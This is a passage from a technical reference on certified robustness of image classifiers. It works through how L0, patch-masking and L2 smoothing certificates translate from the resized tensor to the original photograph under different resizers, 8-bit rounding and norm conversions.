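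Jia, Wang and colleagues (2020) estimated the vote shares more accurately in *Almost Tight L0-norm Certified Robustness of Top-k Predictions against Adversarial Perturbations*. Also keeping 1,000 pixels, they certified 63.4% of ImageNet test images against one changed pixel and 60.8% against five. When they converted L2 certificates from Gaussian smoothing into pixel counts, they certified 22.6% against one changed pixel and none against five.

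### The pixel-count rule

The rule and the figures that follow were derived for this reference. Let c be the largest number of tensor pixels that any one raw pixel can affect. This is the largest number of non-zero entries in any column of W, counted within one colour channel. Changing q raw pixels then changes at most cq tensor pixels, so a tensor certificate for k pixels guarantees the label against changes to

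k / c raw pixels, rounded down.

Nearest-neighbour sampling copies each raw pixel at most once, so c = 1. The same holds for area averaging at a whole-number ratio, where every raw pixel belongs to one block, and for fixed-width kernels that do not overlap. The widened bilinear, bicubic and Lanczos kernels overlap. Their widths are 2s, 4s and 6s, so a raw pixel can lie in 2, 4 or 6 windows along each axis, which gives c = 4, 16 or 36 respectively.

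| Resizer | Tensor pixels one raw pixel can reach | Raw pixels guaranteed when k = 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbour | 1 | 16 |
| Area, whole-number ratio | 1 | 16 |
| Fixed-width bilinear or bicubic, s = 4 | 1 | 16 |
| Area, fractional ratio | up to 4 | 4 |
| Widened bilinear | 4 | 4 |
| Widened bicubic | 16 | 1 |
| Widened Lanczos | 36 | 0 |

When the downscaling ratio is fractional, area averaging spreads some raw pixels across four tensor pixels, because those raw pixels straddle block boundaries both horizontally and vertically. With Lanczos, a guarantee against even one changed raw pixel requires a certificate for k = 36 changed tensor pixels, but the maximum is 34 when each vote keeps 1,000 pixels.

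Even when c = 1, the certified number of changed pixels does not grow with the size of the photograph. Sixteen pixels are 0.03% of the tensor but only 0.002% of an 896×896 photograph.

### Why the order differs from L2

The widened kernels came close to the best possible radius in L2 but come last by pixel count. Nearest-neighbour sampling had the smallest L2 radius but ties for first by pixel count. Spreading a raw pixel over many tensor pixels weakens its effect on each, which reduces the L2 size of the change but increases the number of tensor pixels that change.

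The count rule doesn't account for how much downscaling weakens a change to a raw pixel. With a widened bilinear kernel at s = 4, a raw pixel has a weight of at most (7/32)², or 0.048, in any tensor pixel. Changing the raw pixel from black to white therefore moves each tensor pixel by at most about 12 grey levels, while the certificate allows for 255.

An L2 certificate does account for the weakening, and also implies a pixel count. Changing k colour pixels has an L2 size of at most √(3k), so a raw radius R covers any change to fewer than R²/3 pixels. Under area averaging R = s · r, so the limit is s²r²/3. With r = 1, the limit on the tensor itself is less than one pixel, but at s = 4 the certificate covers any change to five raw pixels. Widened bilinear and bicubic kernels also give five, because their gains are almost the same.

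Hedayatnia and colleagues certified 64% of their test images at r = 1, so with an antialiased resizer at s = 4 their system would certify 64% against five changed raw pixels. Jia and colleagues' 60.8% at five tensor pixels also holds for five raw pixels under area averaging, but with a widened bicubic kernel, guaranteeing five raw pixels would require a tensor certificate for 80. The two percentages don't compare the methods fairly because the networks and test images differ. Still, Gaussian smoothing does much worse against changed pixels in the tensor but is at least competitive against changed pixels in the original photograph.

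Certifying the resizer and network together could also avoid the waste. In *Tight Robustness Certification Through the Convex Hull of ℓ0 Attacks*, Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen (2025) prove that the largest increase t changed pixels can cause in a linear function is the sum of the t largest single-pixel contributions. If W were the network's first layer, its small weights would already have scaled those contributions down. So far they have tested their verifier only on small images, from MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10.

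### Masking out a patch

A patch attack models something like a printed sticker. The attacker controls every pixel inside a square and can put the square anywhere in the image. A patch 32 pixels wide contains 1,024 pixels, far more than the counting certificates above can handle, but the defender knows that they all lie within one square.

Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2021), in *PatchCleanser*, use this by covering parts of the image with masks. For a 32-pixel patch on a 224-pixel tensor, their formula gives 36 masks, each 64 pixels wide and at most 33 pixels from the next, so at least one of them hides the whole patch wherever it is. The classifier then works in three steps:

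1. Classify the image under each mask. If all 36 labels agree, return that label.
2. Otherwise, take each mask that gave a minority label and add every possible second mask. If the label never changes, return it.
3. If no minority label passes this test, return the majority label.

Suppose the network labels the clean image correctly under every pair of masks, as the certificate requires, and an attacker then adds a patch. At least one first mask hides the patch and gives the correct label, so the labels in step 1 cannot all agree on a wrong one. A wrong label cannot pass step 2 either, because one of the second masks hides the patch and gives the correct label. If a wrong label has the majority, the correct label is in the minority and passes step 2 because its first mask already hides the patch, so the classifier never reaches step 3 with a wrong majority.

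Xiang and colleagues resize and crop ImageNet pictures to 224 × 224 before masking them. They certify 62.1% of the test images against a 32 × 32 patch, which covers about 2% of the cropped image, and their accuracy on clean images is 83.9%. *CertMask* (Lyu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports certifying 75.5% for the same patch size with a single round of masks. That figure is less secure, because the paper proves that the masks cover every patch position often enough, but not that the voting rule always picks the correct label when the attacker influences the remaining votes.

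The picture a classifier receives may already contain a patch. If that patch has changed the network's label, the usual masking certificate always fails, because hiding the patch changes the label back. *MRCert* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2026) avoids this failure by checking combinations of up to four masks. In a test with 16-pixel patches on 224-pixel ImageNet pictures, it certified the correct label for 35.1% of the pictures whose patch had fooled the undefended network. *PatchCURE* (2023), a framework for making patch defences more efficient, certified none of them. On clean pictures, PatchCURE does better. Against a 32-pixel patch, it certifies 53.4% of them and MRCert certifies 39.5%, both with a clean accuracy of about 81%.

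### The patch-width rule

All these patch sizes refer to the tensor. To find the corresponding size on the photograph, let K be the number of raw pixels that the kernel covers in one direction, and consider a raw patch w pixels wide. A tensor pixel changes only if its window overlaps the patch. The window can start at any of w + K − 1 positions and still overlap, from K − 1 pixels before the patch to the patch's last pixel. At a whole-number ratio, windows start every s pixels, so the number of tensor pixels affected in one direction is at most

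(w + K − 1) / s, rounded up.

If the certificate covers a tensor patch m pixels wide, this number must not exceed m, which gives

w = ms − K + 1.

For nearest neighbour, K = 1 and w = ms. For area averaging, K = s and w = (m − 1)s + 1. For a widened bilinear kernel, K is about 2s, so w is about (m − 2)s + 1. The table applies the rule to m = 32 and s = 4. Its last column gives the tensor patch that a certificate would have to cover to protect 128 raw pixels.

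| Resizer | K | Guaranteed raw width | Share of photograph's area | Tensor width needed for 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbour | 1 | 128 | 2.0% | 32 |
| Fixed-width bilinear | 2 | 127 | 2.0% | 33 |
| Area | 4 | 125 | 1.9% | 33 |
| Fixed-width bicubic | 4 | 125 | 1.9% | 33 |
| Widened bilinear | 8 | 121 | 1.8% | 34 |
| Widened bicubic | 16 | 113 | 1.6% | 36 |
| Widened Lanczos | 24 | 105 | 1.4% | 38 |

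A patch certificate's guarantee carries over to the original image almost intact because a raw patch affects extra tensor pixels only at its edges. Neighbouring raw pixels inside the patch share the same windows, so the certified width shrinks by about one tensor pixel for area averaging and by about two, four or six for the three widened kernels, whatever the size of the photograph. Scattered pixels share no windows, so each acts as a patch of width 1 with its own edge effects. Setting w = 1 in the formula gives K/s tensor pixels per direction, rounded up, which is the count rule. With a widened bilinear kernel, a certificate for a patch 32 tensor pixels wide therefore covers 121 × 121 = 14,641 adjacent raw pixels, while one for 16 scattered tensor pixels covers only four raw pixels.

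The raw width also grows with the photograph's resolution, as it should for a physical sticker, which fills the same share of the picture at any resolution.

To make up for the spill, the defender only has to plan for a tensor patch 38 pixels wide instead of 32, even for Lanczos. Xiang and colleagues certify 59.0% of ImageNet images against a patch with 3% of the pixels, or about 39 pixels wide, so the extra margin lowers the certified share by roughly three percentage points.

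### Hiding pixels before resizing

A defender can avoid both conversions by hiding pixels in the original image before resizing it, just as one can add smoothing noise before resizing. On an 896-pixel photograph, masks 256 pixels wide remove a 128-pixel patch before the resizer's kernel can spread it. However, the network must handle masks whose edges the resizer has blurred.

The benefit could be much larger for scattered pixels. An untested design, worked out for this reference, keeps 1,000 of the photograph's 802,816 pixels for each vote, puts each one in the tensor position it falls on, and marks all other positions as missing. Only about ten pairs of pixels will land on the same position, so the network receives nearly the same kind of input as in Levine and Feizi's experiment. But each raw pixel is visible in one vote in 803 instead of one in 50. If the vote shares stayed the same,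 a label with just enough votes to be safe against 16 changed tensor pixels would be safe against more than 250 changed raw pixels.

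## One photograph through an 8-bit pipeline

A colour photograph has 1024 × 1024 pixels, and every value is a whole number of grey levels from 0 to 255. A resizer reduces it to 256 × 256 by area averaging (s = 4), the pipeline keeps the central 224 × 224 pixels, and a smoothing certificate gives the resulting tensor an L2 radius of r = 1.0. The carry-back rule gives a radius of R = 4.0 for the original photograph. But many resizers round their output to whole numbers, which can reduce the guaranteed radius to as little as 1.0. These calculations are original to this reference.

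On the 0-to-1 scale, a radius of 1.0 equals 255 grey levels. Cohen and colleagues note that a change of this size could shift ten pixels by 80 levels each or 1,000 pixels by 8. The raw radius of 4.0 equals 1,020 levels, enough to shift 1,000 values by 32 levels each or 10,000 values by 10.

### Cropping and the pixel range

The scaling ratio is 1024/256 = 4, and the crop does not change it. Dividing 1024 by 224 instead would give 4.57 and overstate the radius.

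The crop removes 16 resized pixels, equivalent to 64 raw pixels, from each side. This leaves a square 896 raw pixels wide, which contains 2,408,448 of the photograph's 3,145,728 values. The other 737,280 values, nearly a quarter, have no effect on the tensor, so repainting the border cannot change the label. The limit of 4.0 applies only to the part of a change that falls inside the square.

With area averaging at this ratio, the free border is 64 pixels wide because the edge of the crop coincides with the edge of a block. The widened bilinear kernel reads two raw pixels beyond the crop and the widened bicubic kernel reads six, so their free borders are 62 and 58 pixels wide.

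Pixel values must also stay between 0 and 255, so an attacker can't use the changes in the ball of radius 4.0 that would make a pixel darker than black or brighter than white. The proof remains valid because it covers every change in the ball, including the impossible ones. The limits do mean that a change of size 4.0 must alter at least 16 values, because each value can change by at most 1.0, the full range from 0 to 255.

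But the limits rarely make the guaranteed radius larger. To move the tensor by 1.0 with the smallest raw change, an attacker can shift 65,025 of its values by one level each, since √65,025 = 255. Without rounding, this requires shifting all 16 raw values in each of 65,025 blocks by one level, a raw change of length √(16 × 65,025) = 1,020 levels, or exactly 4.0. A block can be shifted by one level in at least one direction unless it contains both a pure black value and a pure white one, and few photographs have many such blocks.

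### How rounding raises the gain

Suppose the resizer rounds each block average to the nearest whole level. A block with nine values of 101 and seven of 102 has an average of 101.44, which rounds to 101. If one value rises from 101 to 102, the average becomes 101.5 and rounds to 102. The resized value therefore rises by a full level instead of the sixteenth of a level it would have risen without rounding, so the tensor changes by as much as the raw image did.

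If raw values could be any real numbers, rounding would have no finite gain at all, because an arbitrarily small change can push an average across a threshold. In an 8-bit photograph the smallest change to a value is one level, which keeps the gain finite. To move a resized value by one level, an attacker has to change at least one raw value by at least one level. To move it by t levels, where t is 2 or more, the sum of the block has to change by at least 16(t − 1). The shortest raw change that does this has a length of 4(t − 1) levels, which is never less than t. So the gain on whole-number images is exactly 1, and

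R = r / 1 = 1.0.

In the worst case, area averaging with rounding guarantees no more than nearest-neighbour sampling does. This happens if at least 65,025 of the 150,528 tensor values (43%) are one level away from flipping.

A cruder argument would have given no guarantee. Rounding moves each value in the original and altered tensors by at most half a level. Over 150,528 values, rounding alone could change the difference between the two tensors by as much as 388 levels in L2, or 1.52, which is more than r.

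### A typical photograph

Few photographs have so many averages right next to a threshold. The remainder when a block's sum is divided by 16 determines how much the sum must change to alter the rounded average. If the remainder is 7, adding one level to the sum makes the average round up instead of down, and if it is 8, subtracting one level makes it round down instead of up. Remainders of 6 and 9 need two levels, and so on up to 0 and 15, which need eight. The smallest raw change that shifts a sum by k levels changes k different raw values by one level each, which adds k to the squared length of the raw change, whereas changing a single value by k levels would add k².

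Assume that the resizer rounds once, and that the remainders are independent and all 16 are equally common. Each pair of remainders then accounts for an eighth of the tensor, or 18,816 values. An attacker who wants to flip 65,025 values as cheaply as possible starts with the blocks closest to a threshold:

| Remainder | Levels needed per flip | Values flipped | Squared raw change |
|---|---|---|---|
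| 7 or 8 | 1 | 18,816 | 18,816 |
| 6 or 9 | 2 | 18,816 | 37,632 |
| 5 or 10 | 3 | 18,816 | 56,448 |
| 4 or 11 | 4 | 8,577 | 34,308 |
| Total | | 65,025 | 147,204 |

The length of the raw change is √147,204 = 384 levels, and 384/255 = 1.50. Moving some values by two levels instead would not make the raw change shorter. The second level adds three to the squared tensor change but at least 15 to the squared raw change. That is at least five units of squared raw change per unit of squared tensor change, and no flip in the table requires more than four. So no raw change shorter than 1.50 can move this tensor by 1.0, and the certificate guarantees R = 1.50.

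The table assumes that exact halves round up. Some software rounds them to the nearest even number, which affects which remainders need only a small change to round differently, but not how many, so the total is the same. Chance variation in the remainders also has little effect, since a group of 18,816 would typically be off by about 130.

The assumption that all remainders are equally common is more doubtful. It suits textured or noisy areas, but a flat area has blocks of 16 equal values, whose remainder is 0. If a fifth of the blocks were flat and the rest followed the assumption, R would be 1.64. For a completely flat picture it would be about 2.8. An operator can avoid the assumption by computing the remainders of a particular photograph, which is easy. Sorting the flips by the number of levels each needs and adding up the smallest 65,025 gives that photograph's R, provided that none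 of them needs more than five levels. If any do, two-level shifts can require less change, and the operator has to include them.

The attacker in this calculation flips the values that need the smallest raw change, and the remainder determines whether each flip goes up or down. This produces a nearly random pattern of small increases and decreases, which is unlikely to be the pattern that fools the network. If every flip had to go in a prescribed direction, the attacker would need a raw change of about 2.0. The real pipeline is therefore probably more robust than we would infer from the 1.50 figure, but we cannot show this from the certificate alone.

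Rounding does the most damage to small certificates:

| Tensor radius r | R, no rounding | R, typical photograph | R, worst photograph |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1.0 | 4 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| 2.0 | 8 | 4.6 | 3.5 |
| 3.0 | 12 | 8.1 | 6.5 |

At r = 0.5, the attacker needs to flip only 16,256 values, and a typical photograph has more than that within one level of a threshold. Area averaging then gives no increase in the radius at all. At r = 3.0, the attacker has to move most values by about two levels. The first level adds 1 to 8 to the squared raw change instead of the 16 it would add without rounding, and the second adds 18 to 32 instead of 48, so rounding saves the attacker proportionally less. (The last two rows assume that halves round up. Rounding them to even numbers lowers the worst-case figures by less than a tenth.)

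A fixed-width bilinear resizer gives a weaker guarantee. At s = 4 it averages four raw values, so half of all remainders are one level from a threshold, and the attacker can find 65,025 such remainders in a typical photograph. R at r = 1.0 falls from 2.0 to 1.0.

### Where libraries round

The assumption of a single rounding step holds for OpenCV. In the copy of the OpenCV 4.5.3 source hosted by DragonFly BSD, area averaging at a whole-number ratio sums each block, multiplies the sum by one over the number of pixels, and converts the result to the output type once. According to OpenCV's description, this conversion rounds to the nearest integer and then clips to the valid range.

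According to Pillow's handbook, its area-averaging filter, BOX, gives each source pixel the same weight in the one output pixel it contributes to. But in the source code, Pillow resizes 8-bit images in two passes, first along the rows and then down the columns, and rounds to whole numbers after each. The Rust library mlxrs, whose output matches Pillow 12.2 byte for byte, also produces an 8-bit intermediate image, so this behaviour is still current.

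The extra rounding gives the attacker more thresholds to exploit. At s = 4, each resized value now depends on four row averages, and each of those has its own remainder. Half of the resized values flip if one row average moves by a level in the right direction. The chance that at least one of the four needs only a single raw level is 1 − (3/4)⁴, or 68%. So about 34% of all resized values flip after a one-level change to one raw value, compared with 12.5% under a single rounding. The attacker flips all 51,450 of these and then 13,575 that need two levels. The squared raw change is

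51,450 + 2 × 13,575 = 78,600,

and its length is 280 levels, or R = 1.10. The worst case is still 1.0.

| Area averaging at s = 4, r = 1.0 | R | Raw values that may change by one level |
|---|---|---|
| No rounding | 4.0 | 1,040,400 (43% of those in the crop) |
| One rounding, typical photograph | 1.50 | 147,204 (6.1%) |
| Two roundings, typical photograph | 1.10 | 78,600 (3.3%) |
| Either kind of rounding, worst photograph | 1.0 | 65,025 (2.7%) |

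PyTorch's image library, torchvision, also returns 8-bit output for 8-bit input. A comment in PyTorch's source describes two ways to resize 8-bit tensors, either directly or by converting them to floating point and back, and both round the result. A guide to the library, Debian's *transforms.rst*, includes an example pipeline that crops and resizes an 8-bit picture before converting it to floating point, which is too late to preserve the fractions of a level lost in rounding.

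TensorFlow keeps the fractions. Its *tf.raw_ops.ResizeArea* always outputs floating-point numbers, whatever the input type, and the documentation describes the averaging as the same as OpenCV's. TensorFlow's general resize function also returns 32-bit floating-point numbers for every method except nearest neighbour, which needs no rounding. A 32-bit floating-point number can store sixteenths of a grey level exactly, so at s = 4 nothing is lost to rounding and R is 4.0 again.

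In other libraries, the owner can avoid the loss by converting the photograph to floating point before resizing and leaving the result unrounded. The owner then has to certify the pictures again, because r may differ slightly on the unrounded tensor. Adding the smoothing noise to the raw image also avoids the loss, because the rounding is then part of the base classifier.

### Converting between norms

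Rounding matters so much in L2 because an attacker can spread many one-level changes over the photograph. In L-infinity, rounding makes no difference as long as exact halves round up. If every raw value moves by at most one level, every block average moves by at most one level, and so does every rounded average. Rounding halves to the nearest even number can double a one-level change, because averages of 100.5 and 101.5 round to 100 and 102. Under either rounding rule, an L2 certificate gives only a tiny L-infinity guarantee.

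To convert an L2 certificate on the tensor into an L-infinity guarantee on the raw image, one needs the largest L2 change that the resizer can produce when no raw value changes by more than 1:

‖W‖∞→2 = the maximum of ‖Wd‖₂ over all d with ‖d‖∞ ≤ 1.

This is the infinity-to-2 operator norm. In *Adversarial robustness via robust low rank representations*, Awasthi, Jain and colleagues (2020) divide the L2 radius by this norm to get an L-infinity radius for a network that receives its input through a linear map. Computing the norm is NP-hard in general, so no known method is fast for every large matrix. An underestimate of the norm would make the radius too large, so they developed an algorithm that returns an upper bound with a proof that it is correct.

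For resizers without negative weights the answer is simple. No resized value can move by more than 1, and brightening everything by 1 moves all of them by exactly 1. The norm is therefore √150,528 = 388, and the raw L-infinity radius is

1.0 / 388 = 0.00258, or 0.66 of a grey level.

Pixel values in an 8-bit image are whole numbers, so none can change by two thirds of a level. The only 8-bit image within this radius is the photograph itself, so the guarantee covers no altered version of it. Brightening every pixel by one level moves the tensor by 1.52, so a certificate would need r of at least 1.52 to cover that change.

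Negative weights reduce the radius further. With the fixed-width bicubic kernel (a = −0.5) at s = 4, the windows do not overlap, so an attacker can choose the worst signs for every window at once. The norm rises to 1.5625 × 388 = 606, and the radius falls to 0.42 of a level. When windows overlap, the worst signs for one may not be the worst for the next, and finding the exact norm becomes a hard problem of the kind Awasthi and colleagues address.

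They also show that a linear map can enlarge an L-infinity radius. For CIFAR-10 pictures, which have 3,072 values, the norm without a map is √3,072 = 55.4. They kept 200 well-chosen directions for each colour channel and proved an upper bound of 30.2 on the norm, which makes the radius about 1.8 times as large. However, their radius limits changes to the coefficients of a discrete cosine transform, which describes a picture as a sum of wave patterns, rather than changes to pixel values.

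Block averaging also reduces dimension, but it does not bring this benefit. It can be written as a projection that replaces each raw value with its block's average, keeping 150,528 of 2,408,448 directions. According to Awasthi and colleagues, the norm of such a projection lies between the square roots of these numbers, 388 and 1,552. For block averaging, the norm is at the upper end because the projection leaves a uniform increase in brightness unchanged. Any projection that preserves overall brightness has this problem when changes are measured in pixel values.

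Converting in the other direction uses the L2 length of the longest row of W, which is 1/4 for area averaging at s = 4. If the tensor certificate allows every value to move by up to ε, a raw change of L2 length up to 4ε is safe.

| Tensor certificate | Raw norm | Divide by | Raw guarantee without rounding |
|---|---|---|---|
| L2, 1.0 | L2 | 1/4 | 4.0 |
| L2, 1.0 | L-infinity | 388 | 0.66 level |
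| L-infinity, 2 levels | L-infinity | 1 | 2 levels |
| L-infinity, 2 levels | L2 | 1/4 | 8 levels, or 0.031 |

The figure in the last row is small because an attacker limited only by L2 length can put the whole change into one block. Converting a certificate from one norm to another usually weakens it a lot, so an owner who cares about L-infinity should certify the tensor in L-infinity.

Counting changed pixels gives a better result. With R = 4.0, the earlier rule, R²/3, guarantees the label against arbitrary changes to five raw pixels. Following the changes through W directly raises this to nine. Changing q pixels does the most damage when they are all in one block, where they move each of the three colour averages by at most q/16. The L2 change is then at most √3 × q/16, which is 0.97 for nine pixels and 1.08 for ten, against a limit of 1.0. With nine pixels changed, each average moves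 by at most 144 levels after rounding, so the L2 change is at most 144 × √3 = 249 levels, below the limit of 255. The nine-pixel guarantee therefore survives rounding, even though rounding reduces the L2 radius from 4.0 to 1.0 in the worst case.

### A statement to publish

A published radius needs enough detail for a reader to reconstruct W. The names of the resizing method and the library are not enough. Torchvision 0.17, for example, turned on antialiasing by default for tensors, which previously had none by default. The same line of bilinear resizing code at s = 4 can therefore have an unrounded R of 2.0 before the change and 3.99 after it.

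The statement should also refer to the decoded image, meaning the array of pixel values and not the JPEG file, because decompression is not part of W. A developer whose resizer returns 8-bit values should publish R = 1.0, or a larger figure computed from the remainders of the photograph in question. With unrounded output, the statement for this photograph could read:

This guarantee applies to one decoded RGB image of 1024 × 1024 pixels with 8 bits per channel. The pipeline reduces it to 256 × 256 pixels by area averaging (TensorFlow, ResizeArea, with the version number given here), keeps the results as unrounded 32-bit floating-point numbers, and passes the central 224 × 224 pixels to the classifier. With pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, the predicted label stays the same under any change to the central 896 × 896 pixels of the original image whose L2 norm is below 4.0, even if the pixels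 outside that area also change by any amount. The certificate relies on random sampling and has at most a 0.1% chance of being wrong. It does not show that the label is correct or cover every change of one grey level per pixel.
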